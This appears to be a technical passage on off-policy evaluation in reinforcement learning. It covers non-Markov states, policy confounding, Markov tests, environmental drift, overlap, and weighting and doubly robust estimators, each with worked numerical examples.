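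Kato instead assumes only that the policy's average over time converges. This covers algorithms that choose each action deterministically but alternate between actions to keep them in a chosen ratio. In each round, one action has probability 1 and the others have probability 0, so weighting by that round's probabilities would mean dividing by zero. Kato's method divides by an estimate of the average probability. It relies on every round having the same distribution of cases and potential outcomes, so that it doesn't matter when the agent took an action. Long-run returns from a learning agent don't meet this condition, because they also depend on the policy that acts afterwards, which may be better in later rounds.

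## Whether the recorded state is Markov and the environment stable

Predictions from a record can be wrong because the recorded state leaves out history that affects outcomes, even if one unchanging policy produced the record and the record includes everything that policy used. They can also be wrong because the environment changed during the record.

### A state that loses history

Suppose a drug always prevents a crisis that day if the patient didn't take it the day before, and always causes one if they did. On days without the drug, 40% of patients have no crisis. The staff flip a fair coin each morning to decide whether to treat, and the analyst uses that morning's chart as the state, which doesn't record yesterday's dose.

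Half of the treated days in the record follow an untreated day, so the mean outcome is 0.5 with the drug and 0.4 without it. Both means are causal, because a coin decided who got the drug. But suppose the analyst puts them into the Bellman equation to predict ten-day totals for a patient with no recent dose:

| Policy | Predicted crisis-free days | Actual crisis-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 4 | 4 |
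| Treat every day | 5 | 1 |
| Treat every other day, starting today | 4.5 | 7 |

The analyst would choose daily treatment, which is the worst of the three. The mean of 0.5 is an average over the histories that the coin produced, and a different policy produces different histories. Adding yesterday's action to the state corrects all three predictions.

Unlike a non-Markov state, hidden confounding biases even the estimated effect on today's outcome. In the ward, yesterday's dose did not influence today's coin flip, so the estimated one-day effect is correct for that ward. The error appears only when the analyst chains days together or applies the result to patients with other histories. Omitting one variable can cause both problems, as when the shipping company's algorithm ignored a previous price that influenced both staff and customers.

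Researchers who study partially observable environments make the same distinction. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (2024) calls such an environment unconfounded if the behaviour policy depends on the observations, and confounded if it depends on the hidden state. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) simulates the confounded case with a recorded action that matches a hidden binary state with probability 1 − ε. The naive estimate of a random policy's value is correct only when ε = ½, the one value at which the action is independent of the hidden state.

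Leaving history out of the recorded state limits the choice of methods even without confounding. Methods that reweight individual states by how often the target policy would visit them require the Markov property. Weighting whole runs doesn't, but very few long runs match a policy such as daily treatment. Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, avoid weighting whole runs by using earlier and later observations as proxies for the hidden state.

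### The key and the door

A policy can also make an inadequate state look adequate. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*. One of their examples is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. In the version in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), the locations run from 0 to 6 and the agent starts each training run at location 2. It has to fetch the key and then walk to the door. The reward for reaching the door is 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step carries a small penalty.

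A well-trained agent always has the key when it reaches location 6. In its log, moving right from location 6 always succeeds, so location alone predicts the reward perfectly. If someone places the agent at location 6 without the key, moving right fails.

In this example the location is confounded, not the action, because the agent's earlier moves determined both where it is and whether it has the key. If the agent took its usual route and was ordered to move right at location 6, the result would be the same as in the log. Predictions from the log fail for agents that reach location 6 by another route.

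Suau and colleagues define the problem for any *state representation* Φ(s), meaning the variables that an agent or analyst keeps from the full state s. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next Φ(s). The left side is the mean reward among the states that π visits. The right side sets the variables in Φ(s) by intervention and considers every full state that shares those values, whether or not π ever visits it. At location 6 the left side is 1, while the right side is 1 or 0 depending on the key. It has no single value until someone specifies how often the agent has the key.

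A *π-Markov* representation needs to satisfy the Markov conditions only for the states and actions that occur under π. Location alone is π-Markov on the trained agent's walk to the door, but a Markov representation of the whole corridor must include both location and key. Suau and colleagues prove that if a π-Markov representation contains only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, π has confounded it.

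Logging the complete state doesn't prevent this, because a neural network can learn to ignore part of its input. In the Diversion environment, the agent sees its column and row, but its best route never enters the bottom row. After training, it ignores its row and fails when a diversion forces it downwards.

Suau and colleagues trained agents on Diversion, the corridor, and a maze in which a signal at the start shows which exit gives the reward. They then tested each agent in an altered version that forced it off its usual route. PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's runs, first improved in the altered versions and then got worse as it settled on one route. DQN, which learns from a replay buffer, performed optimally in both the original and altered versions. The old runs in the buffer help here because early versions of the agent wandered and sometimes reached the door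 without the key, although old runs can bias average returns.

The protection depends on the buffer's size. In the maze, DQN remained reliable with a buffer of 100,000 steps but deteriorated with one of 10,000, unless it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the maze, but random noise was not enough in the corridor. Suau and colleagues designed these small environments to expose the problem and leave open how common it is elsewhere. They do cite earlier findings that game-playing agents relied on irrelevant cues such as background clouds or a timer.

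### What the advantage function changes

Suau's later paper examines whether training on advantages instead of Q-values makes an agent less likely to ignore the key. The table shows the situation at location 6 for three policies. The baseline for the advantages is the average value of being at location 6, with or without the key.

| Chance of the best action at each step | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right, with key | Advantage of moving right, without key |
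|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it under every policy. If an agent trains on Q-values, each routine success reinforces "move right at location 6" at full strength, and a failure without the key has almost no effect. With advantages, a routine success counts for almost nothing and a rare failure counts heavily. In general,

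A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃],

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state and action among all cases with the same representation, and Q̃ is the average value of the other cases. The more common a case is, the smaller its advantage.

In the same three environments, PPO performed well off its usual route when trained on advantages and poorly when trained on Q-values. PPO had failed in the earlier experiments even though it was trained on advantages. Suau suspects this is because most PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch, which removes the benefit. In the corridor, turning on this rescaling made the agent fail again.

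Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the exact policy gradient, so it helps only because training uses limited batches. The benefit also requires some visits without the key, since a failure that never occurs can't influence training. An analyst with only the trained agent's log therefore gains nothing from using advantages. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and doesn't guarantee that the learned representation will be causal.

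### Testing the Markov property

An analyst can partly check a state by asking whether earlier history improves predictions. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turned this idea into a formal test:

1. Train a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train another forest to work backwards, from the current state and action to the previous ones.
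3. On runs that the forests haven't seen, multiply the error of each forward prediction by the error of a backward prediction from the same time or earlier. In a Markov environment, these products average about zero.
4. Repeat this for many functions of the variables and for different gaps between the two predictions, and take the largest average, scaled for sample size.
5. Simulate how large this maximum would be by chance in a Markov environment, and reject the Markov property if the actual maximum is larger.

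A simplified version of the test, applied to the coin-flipping ward, shows how it detects missing history. The forward forest predicts today's outcome, and the backward forest predicts whether the patient had the drug yesterday. Suppose the chart doesn't help predict either. On treated days, both predictions are 0.5. If the patient had no drug yesterday, the outcome is 1, so the errors are +0.5 for the outcome and −0.5 for yesterday's drug. If the patient did have it, the errors are −0.5 and +0.5. The product is −0.25 in both cases. On untreated days the products average zero, so the overall average is −0.125, and with enough data the test would reject the hypothesis that the recorded state is Markov.

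If the environment is Markov and the policy uses only the current state, the products of the forward and backward forests' errors average zero as long as either forest is accurate. For example, suppose the forward forest's predictions are all too low by 0.1. If the backward forest is accurate, its errors still average zero in each current state, so the constant 0.1 doesn't change the average product.

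To choose a state, the analyst starts with the current observation and adds one earlier step at a time until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test still rejects it with a long history, Shi and colleagues recommend treating the environment as partially observable.

They applied this procedure to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state was the past hour's blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reports updated results alongside those of a newer test, which uses a neural network to generate possible next states. The last column gives the estimated value of a policy learned with each state, and values closer to zero are better.

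| Hours in the state | p-value, Shi and colleagues' test | p-value, newer test | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.8 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.5 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.8 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.6 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.2 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.9 |

At the 5% level, both tests reject states of up to three hours and accept four. Shi considers the newer test more reliable because the older one sometimes rejects too often. At the 1% level, which Shi and colleagues originally used, the newer test would accept three hours. The policy values strongly favour using more than one hour, but vary irregularly beyond that. They are also estimated from only six people's records, since nobody tried the learned policies on patients.

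### What a rejection or a pass means

A rejection means that history helps to predict what comes next, which can happen even when nothing confounded the actions. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the player can listen for it, hearing the correct side 70% of the time. In their simulated data, the player always listens until the last step and then picks a door at random, so the tiger's location never influences an action. But every earlier sound gives further information about the next one, so no fixed amount of history is a Markov state, and with enough runs the test usually rejects. When they added the tiger's location to the state, the test rejected about as rarely as it should.

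The shop manager's log is the opposite case, because it is confounded but would pass the test. The diabetes records could have the same flaw. People often inject insulin for a meal they are about to eat, and the meal raises their blood glucose. If recent history doesn't predict the meal, the records can pass the test and still make insulin look less effective than it is.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou give another diabetes example. Some models of long-term treatment use only HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as the state. Kidney disease affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the patient's later health. The test will miss this confounder if kidney disease is memoryless given HbA1c, but may detect it if the disease persists in ways HbA1c doesn't capture.

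The trained agent's log from the corridor would pass too, because location predicts everything on the agent's usual route. A pass applies only to the recorded histories. A log may also pass because it contains too little data to reveal a violation, and Shi notes that such tests can't detect every violation.

The severity of a violation is also hard to measure. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) proposes a score between 0 and 1. A random forest first makes a prediction from the current step, and the score measures how much two earlier steps reduce the remaining error. Mysore added increasingly persistent noise to six simulated control tasks. The score rose with the violation in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, but fell in 8. In tasks with few variables, the forest had already captured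 the signal the score was meant to detect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the state is adequate, though a high score can still be useful. In a version of CartPole with some variables hidden, the score detected the problem, and giving the agent access to its history restored the lost performance.

### When the environment drifts

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases in each of two weeks, and one of its actions has no effect. Success is more common in the second week for unrelated reasons, and the agent happens to use the action more often that week.

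| | Cases with the action | Successes | Cases without it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 100 | 20 | 900 | 180 |
| Week two | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 |
| Both weeks | 1,000 | 740 | 1,000 | 260 |

The pooled success rate is 0.74 with the action and 0.26 without it. Within each week, the rate is the same with or without the action, at 0.2 in week one and 0.8 in week two.

The week is a common cause of the action and the outcome because the agent's policy and the environment both changed, whether or not the agent knew that conditions had improved. This bias is harder to avoid than the bias from agents H and L, which affected only rewards that depended on later choices. Here even the estimate of the immediate reward is biased, so building the value from single steps with the Bellman equation doesn't help. The analyst has to add the week to the state.

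If the agent had used the action equally often in both weeks, the pooled difference would have been zero. A constant policy prevents this bias, but the pooled effect can still be out of date. For example, if an action raises success by 0.2 in week one and lowers it by 0.1 in week two, a policy that uses it half the time gives a pooled effect of +0.05. That is a correct average over the two weeks, but anyone who relies on it to choose the action in week two will lower their success.

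Often nobody knows when the environment changed. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method for finding such changes in a recorded dataset, and analysts can also use the method when learning a policy for a changing environment. Checking for drift also helps in interpreting a Markov test, because drift can make the test reject. In the two-week record, ignoring the actions, a success is followed by another success 68% of the time, and a failure is followed by a success only 32% of the time, because past results are evidence of which week it is. An analyst might respond to a rejection by adding more history to the state, when adding the date would solve the problem directly.

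### When past actions change the environment

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, distinguish *passive* change, which has outside causes, from *active* change, which the agent's actions cause. Many environments have both.

Their simplest example is a robot that does one job a day. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors and reduces all later rewards. Suppose each day of running reduces them by 10%. On any day, running still earns 25% more than walking. But over ten days, running every day earns about 65 and walking every day earns 80.

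Conditioning on the date, which corrected the two-week example, is misleading here because it gives the correct effect on today's reward but leaves out the wear, which is part of the effect of running. If the robot's log records the condition of its motors, the analyst can add that to the state and use the Bellman equation as usual. Chandak and colleagues consider cases where the log lacks such a variable and the past can't be repeated, as when a health system's earlier treatments have changed the health of the population.

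Suppose the robot has been running, and an analyst wants to predict what it would earn by walking. The value of a day's walking has fallen from 8 to 7.2 to 6.48 to 5.83. If the robot starts walking now, the value will stay at 5.83. Extending the trend gives 5.25 for the next day, which would be the value after another day of running.

Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, makes this correction in three stages. It first weights the recorded returns to estimate how the target policy would have performed in each past episode. It then applies a second weighting to estimate how that performance would have changed from one episode to the next if the target policy had been acting. Finally, it fits a model of these changes and uses it to forecast future performance. The performance estimates are noisy, and noise in a regression's input makes a trend look weaker than it is. OPEN reduces this bias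 by predicting each episode's performance from the previous episode's estimate before fitting the trend.

OPEN assumes that the environment changes, but that the way it changes stays the same. It also assumes that a policy's next performance depends only on its current performance and on which policy acts in between. This would fail if a robot with worn motors and a robot slowed by cold weather both had a return of 7.2 today, because only the second would recover when the weather improved. Chandak and colleagues also allow the model to use several past performances, which could help distinguish the two robots. OPEN also needs the recorded probability of each action, enough examples of the target policy's actions in the data, and some correlation between successive performance estimates.

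Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with a method that ignores change and one that handles only passive change. They used the robot and three other simulations: a car whose engine wears out, patients with diabetes whose bodies change over time, and an air ambulance service. OPEN's predictions were often much less biased than those of the other two methods, even for the diabetes patients, who changed only passively. But when the environment changed quickly, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that the total error was large.

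### Predicting next month from last month

Another way to predict a policy's future value is to rely on patterns that repeat. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, study decisions such as which video to recommend to each user. Their estimator, OPFV, uses a *time feature* φ(t), such as the day of the week. To predict a policy's value next Saturday, it gives weight only to past cases from Saturdays:

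V̂(t′) = average of { [1(φ(t) = φ(t′)) / p(φ(t′))] × [π(a | x, t′) / π₀(a | x, t)] × [r − f(x, t, a)] + f̄(x, t′) }.

Here t′ is the future date, x is the user's details, r is the recorded reward, and π and π₀ are the target and behaviour policies. The first factor is zero for cases that weren't logged on a Saturday. For the rest, it is one divided by the share of Saturdays in the log, which makes up for the excluded cases. The second factor adjusts for the difference between the policies. The function f is a regression model's prediction of the reward, and f̄ is its average over the target policy's actions on the future date.

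The estimator requires overlap and a log that contains cases with the same time feature as the target date. Shimizu and colleagues prove that any remaining bias comes from the regression model failing to predict changes between dates that share that feature. Suppose success on Saturdays rose steadily from 0.7 to 0.8 during the log and will be 0.9 next Saturday. Past Saturdays average 0.75, so the estimate will be 0.15 too low if the model misses the trend altogether. A random forest, which Shimizu and colleagues use in their simulations, would recover only part of the difference, because it can't predict values beyond those in its training data.

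A more detailed time feature, such as the day and the month together, reduces this bias but leaves fewer matching cases. Shimizu and colleagues therefore choose the feature that minimises the estimated total error. In the two-week example no feature would be enough, because we can't tell from the record whether week three will resemble week one, week two or neither.

In simulations with a year of data and a seasonal pattern, OPFV followed the next year's changes closely. When the seasons explained little of the reward, it did no better than methods that assume a stable environment. Shimizu and colleagues also learned policies from a month of logs from a video app and evaluated them on the following month. The version with a tuned time feature had an average value of 1.67 over ten runs, compared with 1.48 for the best older method, also over ten runs. This is weak evidence of an improvement,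 because the difference of 0.19 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.22.

OPFV also assumes that one recommendation doesn't affect the outcome of the next. If recommendations gradually change users' tastes, the method will miss that part of their effect. Applied to the robot, it would favour running every day.

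## Whether the record contains enough cases of the action

An analyst may be unable to estimate an action's effect because the agent rarely or never took that action, even if the Markov state is complete, the policy is fixed and the environment is stable. Suppose a ward's program scores each patient's severity from 1 to 5 and gives a drug only to patients who score 4 or 5. Among untreated patients, the survival rate is 0.9 at score 1, 0.8 at score 2 and 0.7 at score 3. The hospital wants to know how patients who score 4 or 5 would do without the drug.

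The record has no such cases, so the conditional mean is undefined. Any survival rate from 0 to 1 fits the record equally well, and more years of data from the same program wouldn't narrow the range.

A regression will still give an estimate. A straight line through the three recorded rates predicts 0.6 and 0.5, while a random forest, which predicts from the most similar recorded cases, gives about 0.7 for both scores. If untreated patients deteriorate sharply above a score of 3, the true rates could be 0.3 and 0.1. The regressions are *extrapolating*, which means their predictions depend on the shape of the model rather than on cases of the action at those scores. *DOLCE* (2025) describes the resulting bias as irreducible, because the data contain no information about rewards in the unsupported region.

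The overlap an analyst needs depends on the question. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action that the target policy might take in the same state. To evaluate a policy of treating only patients with a score of 5, the hospital needs records of untreated patients with a score of 4, but not of untreated patients with a score of 5.

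With several decisions, the record must also include the states that the target policy leads to. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) assumes an upper limit on how many times more often the target policy takes an action in a given state than the behaviour policy did, and on how many times more often it reaches a given combination of state and action. A positive probability is enough for identification, but if the agent took an action only once in a million cases, the record will contain very few examples to average.

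### Recording more reasons leaves less to compare

Adding variables to the state guards against hidden confounding but can eliminate overlap. In the hospital example, doctors treat 80% of severe patients. Suppose the record also includes whether a patient looks frail. Half of the severe patients look frail, and doctors treat all of them and 60% of the other half. If frailty affects survival, the analyst has to adjust for it, but the record contains no untreated patients who are both severe and frail to compare with the treated ones.

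If looking frail affects survival only through the prescription, the analyst should not adjust for it. The untreated 20% of severe patients are then a fair comparison group for all the treated severe patients, and adjusting would discard half of the comparison without reducing bias.

When a program follows a fixed rule, a complete log accounts for every action and leaves no variation. Ideally, the record contains every reason for the action, and the rest of the policy's choice is random. Doctors' records are often far from this ideal. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) defends sequential ignorability by arguing that such datasets record the variables behind decisions, but it also lists near-deterministic treatment rules and very rare treatment sequences as common problems.

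### Averages, weights and regressions

Write π(a | s) for the target policy's probability of an action, b(a | s) for the behaviour policy's, and n for the number of cases. For a single decision, the simplest estimator uses averages within each state:

V̂ = Σₛ p̂(s) Σₐ π(a | s) Ȳ(s, a).

The analyst sorts the cases by state and action, averages the outcomes in each group, and weights each average by the target policy's probability of taking that action in that state and by the state's share of cases. This method uses no model of outcomes or treatment that could be wrong, but it is imprecise when groups are small. Of the hospital's 500 severe patients, 100 went untreated and 40% of them survived, which gives a survival estimate with a standard error of about 0.05. If doctors had treated 99% of severe patients, only five would have gone untreated and the standard error would be 0.22. With ten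 yes-or-no variables in the state there are 1,024 states, so 1,000 patients would leave most groups empty.

*Inverse-probability weighting* avoids averaging within every state:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)] rᵢ.

The analyst looks up or estimates the probability of each recorded action, divides the target policy's probability of that action by it, multiplies the result by the reward, and averages. If the target policy gives everyone the drug, each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each treated mild patient gets 1/0.2 = 5. Of the treated patients, 240 severe and 90 mild patients survived, so the estimated survival rate is (240 × 1.25 + 90 × 5)/1,000 = 0.75, which is the correct value.

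The estimate is unbiased when the probabilities are known, however complicated the outcomes are. Wrong probabilities bias it, and small ones make it erratic because a few cases get very large weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n keeps the estimate within the range of recorded rewards but adds a small bias. Replacing very small probabilities with a minimum value reduces the variance but adds more bias.

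*Fitted Q evaluation* is a regression version of the stepwise formula. It works backwards:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the last step's reward from the state and action. This gives Q̂ for the last step.
2. For each case one step earlier, calculate rₜ + γ Σₐ π(a | sₜ₊₁) Q̂ₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, a), the recorded reward plus the predicted value of the next state under the target policy.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this sum from that step's state and action, and repeat back to the first step.
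4. Average the first step's predictions over the recorded starting states and the target policy's actions.

Suppose the target policy treats everyone for two days on the ward where the drug also affects the next day's state. The predictions for the last day are 0.9 for mild patients and 0.6 for severe patients. A patient who starts out severe therefore has a value of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.35 crisis-free days.

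This method doesn't use the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it works when nobody logged them, and its estimates usually vary less than weighted ones. But if the regression is badly specified, the estimates are biased, and more data won't remove the bias. Uehara and colleagues note that regression can also work with weaker coverage than weighting needs. For example, a linear model can produce an estimate for an empty group by combining information from other groups. This is useful if the model is right, but if it is wrong, the estimate has the same problem as the straight line through the severity scores.

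### Twenty decisions

To evaluate a sequence of actions by weighting, the analyst multiplies the ratios:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ λₜ rₜ, where λₜ = ∏ₖ≤ₜ π(aₖ | sₖ) / b(aₖ | sₖ).

Suppose an agent chose between two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, the target policy prescribes one action at each step, and the only reward is success or failure at the end. On average, one run in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 matches the target policy. Each matching run gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other run gets a weight of zero. A log of 1,048,576 runs has a 37% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero.

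If the target policy succeeds half the time, the analyst would need about 210 million runs for a standard error of 0.05. The effect of a single action is much easier to estimate if the behaviour policy continues afterwards. Only one choice needs a weight, which is 2, and half of the runs are usable. If half of the usable runs succeed, the analyst would need about 300 runs to estimate the mean outcome after the action with the same standard error.

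The number of steps matters less when the two policies are similar. If the agent had taken the prescribed action 90% of the time, 12% of the runs would match at all 20 steps.

Better weighting of whole histories can't remove this problem. Kallus and Uehara prove that the smallest achievable error variance generally grows exponentially with the number of steps if the analyst doesn't assume the Markov property, but generally only polynomially if the analyst does. The exponential growth applies to any well-behaved estimator, provided the policies keep differing and the outcomes stay random.

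The Markov property helps because two runs in the same state have the same prospects, however they got there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, therefore weight states instead of whole trajectories. This approach, *marginalised weighting*, replaces the product λₜ with

μₜ(s, a) = [dₜ^π(s) / dₜ^b(s)] × [π(a | s) / b(a | s)],

where dₜ^π(s) and dₜ^b(s) are the probabilities of being in state s at step t under the target and behaviour policies. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, calculate it step by step:

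1. Take the distribution of starting states from the record, since it is the same for both policies.
2. In each state, weight the recorded transitions by π/b for that one step to estimate where the target policy would lead next.
3. Apply these transition estimates to the current distribution of states to get the next one, and repeat to the last step.
4. Use the same one-step weights to estimate the mean reward in each state, then average over the estimated distribution of states.

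In the 20-step example, if the actions don't change how often each state occurs, every weight is 2 or 0, and half of the runs contribute to the estimate at each step. A run that matches the target policy at step 3 but not at step 4 still contributes to the estimate at step 3.

Xie and colleagues prove that, when the number of runs n is large enough, the mean squared error is at most (4/n) τₐτₛ(Hσ² + H³R²). τₐ and τₛ are the largest ratios for actions and states, H is the number of steps, σ² is the variance of a reward and R is the largest mean reward. If the ratios stay the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies this bound by at most eight. In the example, going from 20 steps to 40 squares the number of action sequences, to about a trillion.

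If the environment also responds the same way at every step, the analyst can pool steps as well as runs. Uehara and colleagues point out that a single long run can then be enough.

Marginalised weighting gives wrong estimates if the state isn't Markov, as with the drug that works only if the patient didn't take it the day before. Adding yesterday's dose to the state corrects the estimate but requires a little more data. Each further piece of history makes states rarer, and once the state is the full history, μₜ equals λₜ and marginalised weighting no longer has an advantage.

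### Combining a regression with weights

The prediction-based correction in the tool-review experiment is a special case of *doubly robust* estimation, which uses weights to correct a regression's predictions q̂:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) q̂(sᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b̂(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × [rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)] }.

The table shows estimates of the survival rate if the hospital treated everyone. The true value is 0.75. A survival model that ignores severity predicts 0.66 for every treated patient, and a treatment model that ignores severity predicts a treatment probability of 0.5 for everyone.

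| Outcome model | Treatment model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Includes severity | Includes severity | 0.75 |
| Ignores severity | Includes severity | 0.75 |
| Includes severity | Ignores severity | 0.75 |
| Ignores severity | Ignores severity | 0.66 |

A doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be correct. But it doesn't protect against hidden confounding, because if severity is missing from the record, neither model can adjust for it.

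*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the method to sequences of actions, using the product of weights. Kallus and Uehara replace the product with marginalised weights. Without discounting, each run contributes

Σₜ { μ̂ₜ(rₜ − q̂ₜ) + μ̂ₜ₋₁v̂ₜ },

where v̂ₜ is the predicted value of the state under the target policy and the weight before the first step is 1. The analyst splits the runs at random into two or more groups, estimates q̂ and μ̂ for each group from the other groups, calculates the contributions and averages them. The split prevents a flexible model from making predictions for runs it has already fitted.

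The errors of the two models multiply, so each can be fairly inaccurate. With 10,000 runs, errors of about 0.1 in each combine to about 0.01, similar to ordinary sampling error. But in practice both models may be wrong, and Kallus and Uehara (2019) warn in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that a doubly robust estimate with a poor Q-function can be worse than weighting alone.

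### How many cases are enough

Current theory summarises overlap in a *coverage* number. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, study a standard method that estimates the Q-function as a linear combination of chosen features. With enough data, its error in estimating a policy's value is, up to a constant and smaller terms, at most

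[V_max / (1 − γ)] × √(C log(1/δ) / n),

where V_max is the largest possible return, δ is the probability that the bound fails and C is the coverage number. If the model has a separate value for each state and action,

C = Σₛ,ₐ μ^π(s, a)² / μ^D(s, a).

Here μ^π is the discounted share of time that the target policy spends on each state-action pair, and μ^D is that pair's share of the record. Data from running the target policy would have C = 1.

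In the hospital example, the policy of treating everyone has C = 0.5²/0.4 + 0.5²/0.1 = 3.125. The analyst therefore needs about three times as many cases to get the same error bound as with data collected under that policy. C would be about 51 if doctors had treated only 1% of mild patients, and infinite if they had treated none.

When there are fewer features than states, C can be finite even where the record has no cases. Suppose equal numbers of untreated patients have severity scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the analyst fits a straight line. Then C is 7 for predictions at score 4 and 14.5 at score 5. These values describe how sampling error grows along the line, but not the error from using a line, because the theorem assumes that the true Q-function is linear in the features.

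The same paper shows that regression and marginalised weighting give the same estimate when both use the same linear features, and that C is then the average squared weight. Choosing between them therefore can't make up for poor coverage.

Searching for the best policy can require more coverage than evaluating one chosen in advance. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of sample-size results, Steier (2025) explains that if a standard measure of coverage is infinite, no method can reliably find a better policy without further assumptions. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deploying a learned policy and collecting more data if it is poor.

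### Logs with little or no randomness

Many deployed systems always take the action that they rate highest. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) calls this an extreme form of missing overlap and reports that existing estimators for ranking policies fail drastically. Its method uses the randomness in users' clicks. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) borrows data from other domains. For example, if one hospital treats all severe patients and another treats none, their combined records contain both actions. But the hospital then completely determines whether a severe patient is treated, so the comparison is causal only if severe patients would do equally well at both hospitals under the same treatment.

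A learning agent's log can lose overlap gradually because the agent stops trying actions that have done badly. Sequential ignorability still holds when the agent adapts its choices to the recorded history, as CausalDM's *Preliminary* notes. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) simulates this loss of overlap with 200 cases and two treatments. The first 50 cases get either treatment with equal probability. After that, the probability that case t gets the treatment with the lower average outcome so far is t^(−1/2 + δ), so a lower δ means less exploration.

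With δ = 0, the probability of giving the apparently worse treatment falls to 7% by the last case, and about 14 of the last 150 cases get it. With δ = −0.4, the probability falls to 0.8%, and only about two of the last 150 do. Standard confidence intervals were valid when δ was zero or more and became gradually less reliable below that. The simulated outcomes also rose over time, so the balanced early cases couldn't substitute for the later ones.

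The point at which inference fails depends on the method and the setting. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) allows action probabilities to fall substantially faster than most existing methods allow, as long as the inverse probabilities are stable and each action has enough effective cases.

Designers can prevent the problem by setting a minimum probability for each action. With a minimum of 0.05, no one-step weight exceeds 20. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses known probabilities to construct confidence intervals that stay valid however often the analyst checks the results, even if the reward model is wrong. Because the minimum bounds the weights, the intervals shrink at a predictable rate.

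*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing all actions with equal probability minimises the worst-case error of inverse-probability weighting when nobody knows which policy they will evaluate. Equal probabilities are no longer optimal once the designers know something about the rewards. A website that chose items this way would also show users many items they don't want, and would collect few cases of the actions that a sensible policy would take.

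### Checking a record

The first check is to tabulate how often each action occurs in each state. If there are too many states for a table, the analyst can estimate the probability of each action and look for values near zero. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) summarises overlap by averaging the lowest and highest action probabilities across cases. For treatments such as drug doses, *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) reports the share of people for whom a given dose lies outside the plausible range.

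A second check is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each case's weight. In the original hospital example, estimating the result of treating everyone gives 400 patients a weight of 1.25 and 100 a weight of 5. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,125 = 320, so the 500 treated patients provide about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones. The effective sample size also equals n/C, the number of cases divided by the coverage number.

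Effective sample size can be misleading when overlap fails completely. If doctors never treated mild patients, the remaining weights would all be 1.25 and the effective sample size would rise to 400. The analyst should also check that the weights average about 1 across all patients, counting untreated patients as 0. Here they would average 0.5, because half of the target population is missing from the treated cases.

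When follow-up is long, it helps to calculate the effective sample size separately for each source of weights. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does this for the choice of initial treatment and for staying on it. Most of the loss in effective sample size came from requiring patients to stay on their treatment, and this loss was smaller with shorter follow-up. Restricting the analysis to patients with more than a 1% chance of either treatment also helped at one year, but large problems remained at five years.

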